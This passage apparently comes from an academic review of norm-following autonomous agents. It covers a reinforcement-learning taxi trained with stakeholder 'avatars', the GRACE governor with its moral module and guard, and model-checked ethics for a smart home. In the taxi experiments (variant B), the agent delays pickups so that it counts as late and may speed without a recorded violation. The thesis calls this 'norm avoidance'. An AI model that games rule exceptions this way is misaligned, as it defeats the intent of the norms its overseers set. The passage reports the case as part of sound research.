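3. If the norm is neither accepted nor rejected, it uses a fixed order of stakeholders to remove attacks from lower-ranked ones. If that does not settle the matter, the norm doesn't count.
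4. It returns −1 if the norm is accepted and the agent has not complied with it, and 0 otherwise.

The agent learns to estimate the reward and the number of violations to expect from each action. When choosing, it keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and, of those, picks the one with the highest expected reward.

The third step weakens two features of the Jiminy advisor. It uses a fixed order of stakeholders, which Liao and colleagues had rejected, and it suspends a norm when there is a tie, so a stakeholder can escape a norm just by preventing agreement. The basic version also counts all violations equally, so it would break one serious norm to avoid breaking two trivial ones, although the designer can add weights or rank the norms.

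In the thesis's running example, an autonomous taxi approaches a customer in a city. One norm forbids speeding, and another forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues for an exception to the ban on stopping, since taxis have to pick people up. The law replies that this exception does not hold if there is a parking space nearby, and there is one, so the ban stands. Picking up the customer earns 100, and each moment of waiting costs a little. After training, the agent has these estimates:

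| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent discards stopping and driving at 70 km/h. Of the two remaining actions, driving at 50 km/h has the higher reward, so the agent drives to the parking space at the speed limit. If there were no parking space nearby, the company's exception would apply and the taxi would stop at once.

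Under this strict order of priorities, even a tiny risk of a violation outweighs any reward, so Alcaraz offers a variant with a margin of tolerance. Suppose three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent takes the first, while an agent with a margin of 0.3 takes the second. The margin has to be small, because with a margin of 1 the taxi in the table would stop on the road.

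### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested both versions on a grid of ten by ten squares, with roads, pavements and walls. The taxi had to take a passenger to a building without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road, and each ban except the one on pavements had exceptions. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop. There were four variants:

| Variant | What was different | Result |
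|---|---|---|
| A | the basic task | a reward of 77, where 79 is the most possible without a violation |
| B | no cost for time while the taxi is empty, and a bonus for picking someone up | 140.5, the maximum, without a violation |
| C | a 10% chance that the ban on speeding applies even where there is an exception | the taxi obeyed the ban when it applied |
| D | a short cut across one square of pavement | only the agent with a tolerance of one violation took it |

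In variant A, the taxi lost two points because it could not tell exactly when morning ended, and it stepped back instead of picking up its passenger.

In Variant B, the taxi got its perfect score by waiting until evening before it picked anyone up. The company's avatar treats a taxi that carries a passenger in the evening as late, and lateness is an exception to the ban on speeding. The taxi made itself late so that it could speed, and the judge recorded no violation. The maximum reward of 140.5 is 45 for the pick-up plus 100 for the delivery minus 4.5, which would fit nine fast moves with a penalty of 0.5 each. At the legal speed, the penalty for nine moves would be 9.

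Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. A person who wrote the exception for late customers would object at once and want to add a condition that the taxi must not have caused the delay.

### Changing an agent that has already learnt

After training, the agent no longer needs the avatars. The manufacturer can remove them, which keeps the stakeholders' norms private, and reconnect them after an accident so that investigators can find out which norms applied. But the company cannot correct its exception for late customers by editing an avatar, because the taxi no longer uses the avatars.

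The thesis provides a limited remedy, in which the program adds a label for each norm to the agent's observations during training. "On" means that the norm will apply whatever the avatars argue, "off" means that it will not, and "none" leaves the decision to them. If the agent has trained with random settings, it will adapt when an operator later changes a label. Designers can leave the most sensitive norms without a label so that nobody, including a hacker, can switch them off.

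The labels work only for norms that were present in training. The agent would not have learned how to respond to a new norm, and Alcaraz says that adding one afterwards is not feasible. Each additional norm in training also triples the number of label combinations the agent has to learn to handle, from 27 with three norms to 6,561 with eight. Variant C tested the simplest case, with one norm that the program sometimes forced on but never forced off.

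| Change | Advisor consulted at every decision | Agent trained with the avatars |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a norm | delete it | switch its label off, if the agent has practised with labels |
| Add an exception to a norm | add a permission | retrain, or have an operator switch the norm off in each such case |
| Add a norm | add it, with any new concepts | retrain |
| Add a stakeholder | add its norms and its rank | retrain |

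A designer could combine the two approaches by leaving the avatars connected and letting them set the labels. A new exception, or a new stakeholder's argument about an old norm, would then take effect without retraining. The agent would still plan poorly, because a label indicates only whether a norm will apply at the next step, whereas a trained agent can prepare for a norm that will apply ten steps later. The manufacturer would also have to store the avatars in the device again.

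Retraining may take little effort for a taxi on a grid of a hundred squares. It would take far more for a car on real roads, and it could also change behaviour that nobody wanted to change.

### Keeping the moral reasons outside the agent

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object to training norms into an agent at all. If a single learnt procedure decides both what is useful and what is permissible, they argue, people cannot inspect, test or revise the moral part separately. Their architecture, GRACE, is a governor with three modules:

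- The *moral module* works out which types of action are permissible, such as "protect this information".
- The *decision-making module* contains the original agent, which proposes the most useful concrete action of a permissible type.
- The *guard* checks the proposed action and can block it.

The moral module uses the same logic of reasons and priorities as Dargasz's agent on the bridge, an earlier version of this architecture, and learns from an overseer's corrections in the same way.

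Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary therapy assistant built on a language model. The assistant starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the moral module requires the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The overseer objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable harm. The moral module then adds a rule to report such harms and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only rule that had applied.

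The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. Reporting now outranks privacy, but nothing ranks it against the patient's wishes. Reporting and not intervening therefore both count as permissible, and the decision-making module chooses between them, perhaps after estimating how real the danger is. So a module that was supposed to deal only with usefulness decides the hardest moral question in the example. The overseer could settle the matter with another correction, but only after a patient had depended on the language model's choice.

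The guard's test also seems too weak. As Jahn and colleagues define it, an action passes if it belongs to at least one permissible type. Suppose a patient mentions a home address and asks not to talk about family. A reply that avoids the family but gives away the address would pass because it follows the patient's wish, even though the assistant could easily have withheld the address too. The guard ought to require an action to meet every obligation that is compatible with the others.

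GRACE is easier to amend than the trained taxi. A new prohibition takes effect as soon as the moral module adds it, because the guard can block the actions that the prohibition rules out. A new duty, such as rescuing someone, is harder to add because blocking actions does not teach an agent how to fulfill it. A language model may already be able to carry out a new instruction, but a delivery robot would probably need more training.

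Jahn and colleagues say that GRACE can contain agents of almost any design, and that reasons usually carry over between contexts. For example, harm counts against an action in both therapy and transport, though a new setting may add exceptions. This is plausible for a reason stated so generally, but the rule "report foreseeable harm" is easier to reuse than the parts of the system that detect when it applies and check whether the agent has followed it. The therapy assistant has to recognise a risk in a patient's words, and its guard may reject a phone call as a report of harm if the number isn't an emergency number. A car would need to recognise different dangers and use a different test for whether it had responded to them.

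### Checking the norms when the context changes

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) let an agent switch between moral contexts, and they then prove that certain rules hold in all of them. Each context has a *guard formula*, a condition that determines when it applies, and a list of changes to the agent's default values. In a smart home, for instance, being able to see is normally worth 10 but drops to 0 at night when people are asleep, so the agent has no reason to turn on the lights.

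The same contexts can serve more than one moral theory. Dennis and colleagues built a utilitarian agent and a Kantian one, which must not use anyone merely as a means. When noisy children disturb a parent, the house can turn on the games console to keep them quiet. The utilitarian agent does this whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian agent does it only for the presents, because then the children also benefit from the goal. (The Kantian test only vetoes actions. On a quiet evening it permits evacuating the house as readily as turning on the lights, so the agent uses utilities to choose among whatever remains.)

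Users may change such settings as their views change, and some mistakes are too dangerous to discover by trial and error. Dennis and colleagues therefore use *model checking*, in which a program examines every possible course of events. They proved that both agents always try to evacuate the house if they believe there is a fire, in any combination or sequence of contexts. If a change had broken this rule, the program would have returned a situation in which the rule fails. The proof assumes the agent believes there is a fire, so it does not cover fires that a broken smoke detector misses.

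This kind of check would have caught the display's bad advice. The speaker's norms mention three facts that could differ on another device: whether it collects data, whether there is a threat, and whether its manufacturer is registered in Norway. A program that tested all eight combinations of these facts, using every level of the Jiminy advisor, would show that the obligation to comply with the law is missing in three. One is the display's case, and in the other two the device collects data and there is no threat.

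*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues that a system still needs verification even if stakeholders have approved every norm, and that verification should test both whether the program reasons correctly and whether people gave it the right rules. It suggests that a system that learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag preferences that seem contrary to ordinary ethics.

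Dennis and colleagues avoid conflicts between contexts by requiring any two contexts that can occur together to agree on every value they both set. This keeps the proof manageable, but it excludes the disagreements between stakeholders that the Jiminy advisor is meant to handle. If the parents and the lawmaker each supplied settings for the same evening, they would have to agree before the house could use the settings.

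### How much reuse has anyone shown?

The best evidence concerns changes to the rules of a single system. Chaput and colleagues' agents adapted to new rules, the taxi obeyed a norm that the program switched on, and the agent on the bridge learnt from corrections. All three were tested in simulators, and the researchers or their programs supplied the changes.

There is some evidence that an engine can be reused in another field, though designs have been reused more widely than finished programs. AJAR began with energy grids, and Alcaraz adapted it to taxis, but had to change what the judges argue about and how the agent uses their verdicts. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations of GRACE, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They are still building the full system and have not yet measured how well it generalises or handles advice from real overseers.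 Other researchers could test AJAR in a new field, since its code, *AJAR* (2023), is open source.

The claim that stakeholders can be added, or norms moved to another device, so far rests mostly on argument. Liao and colleagues separate norms from agents, which makes both changes possible in principle, but they report no trial of either. The taxi experiments used two street maps but kept the same three norms, vehicle, sensors and stakeholders. A more demanding test would move one family's norms from its smart speaker to a device from another manufacturer, and count the facts, contraries and rankings someone had to rewrite before the family accepted the advice.
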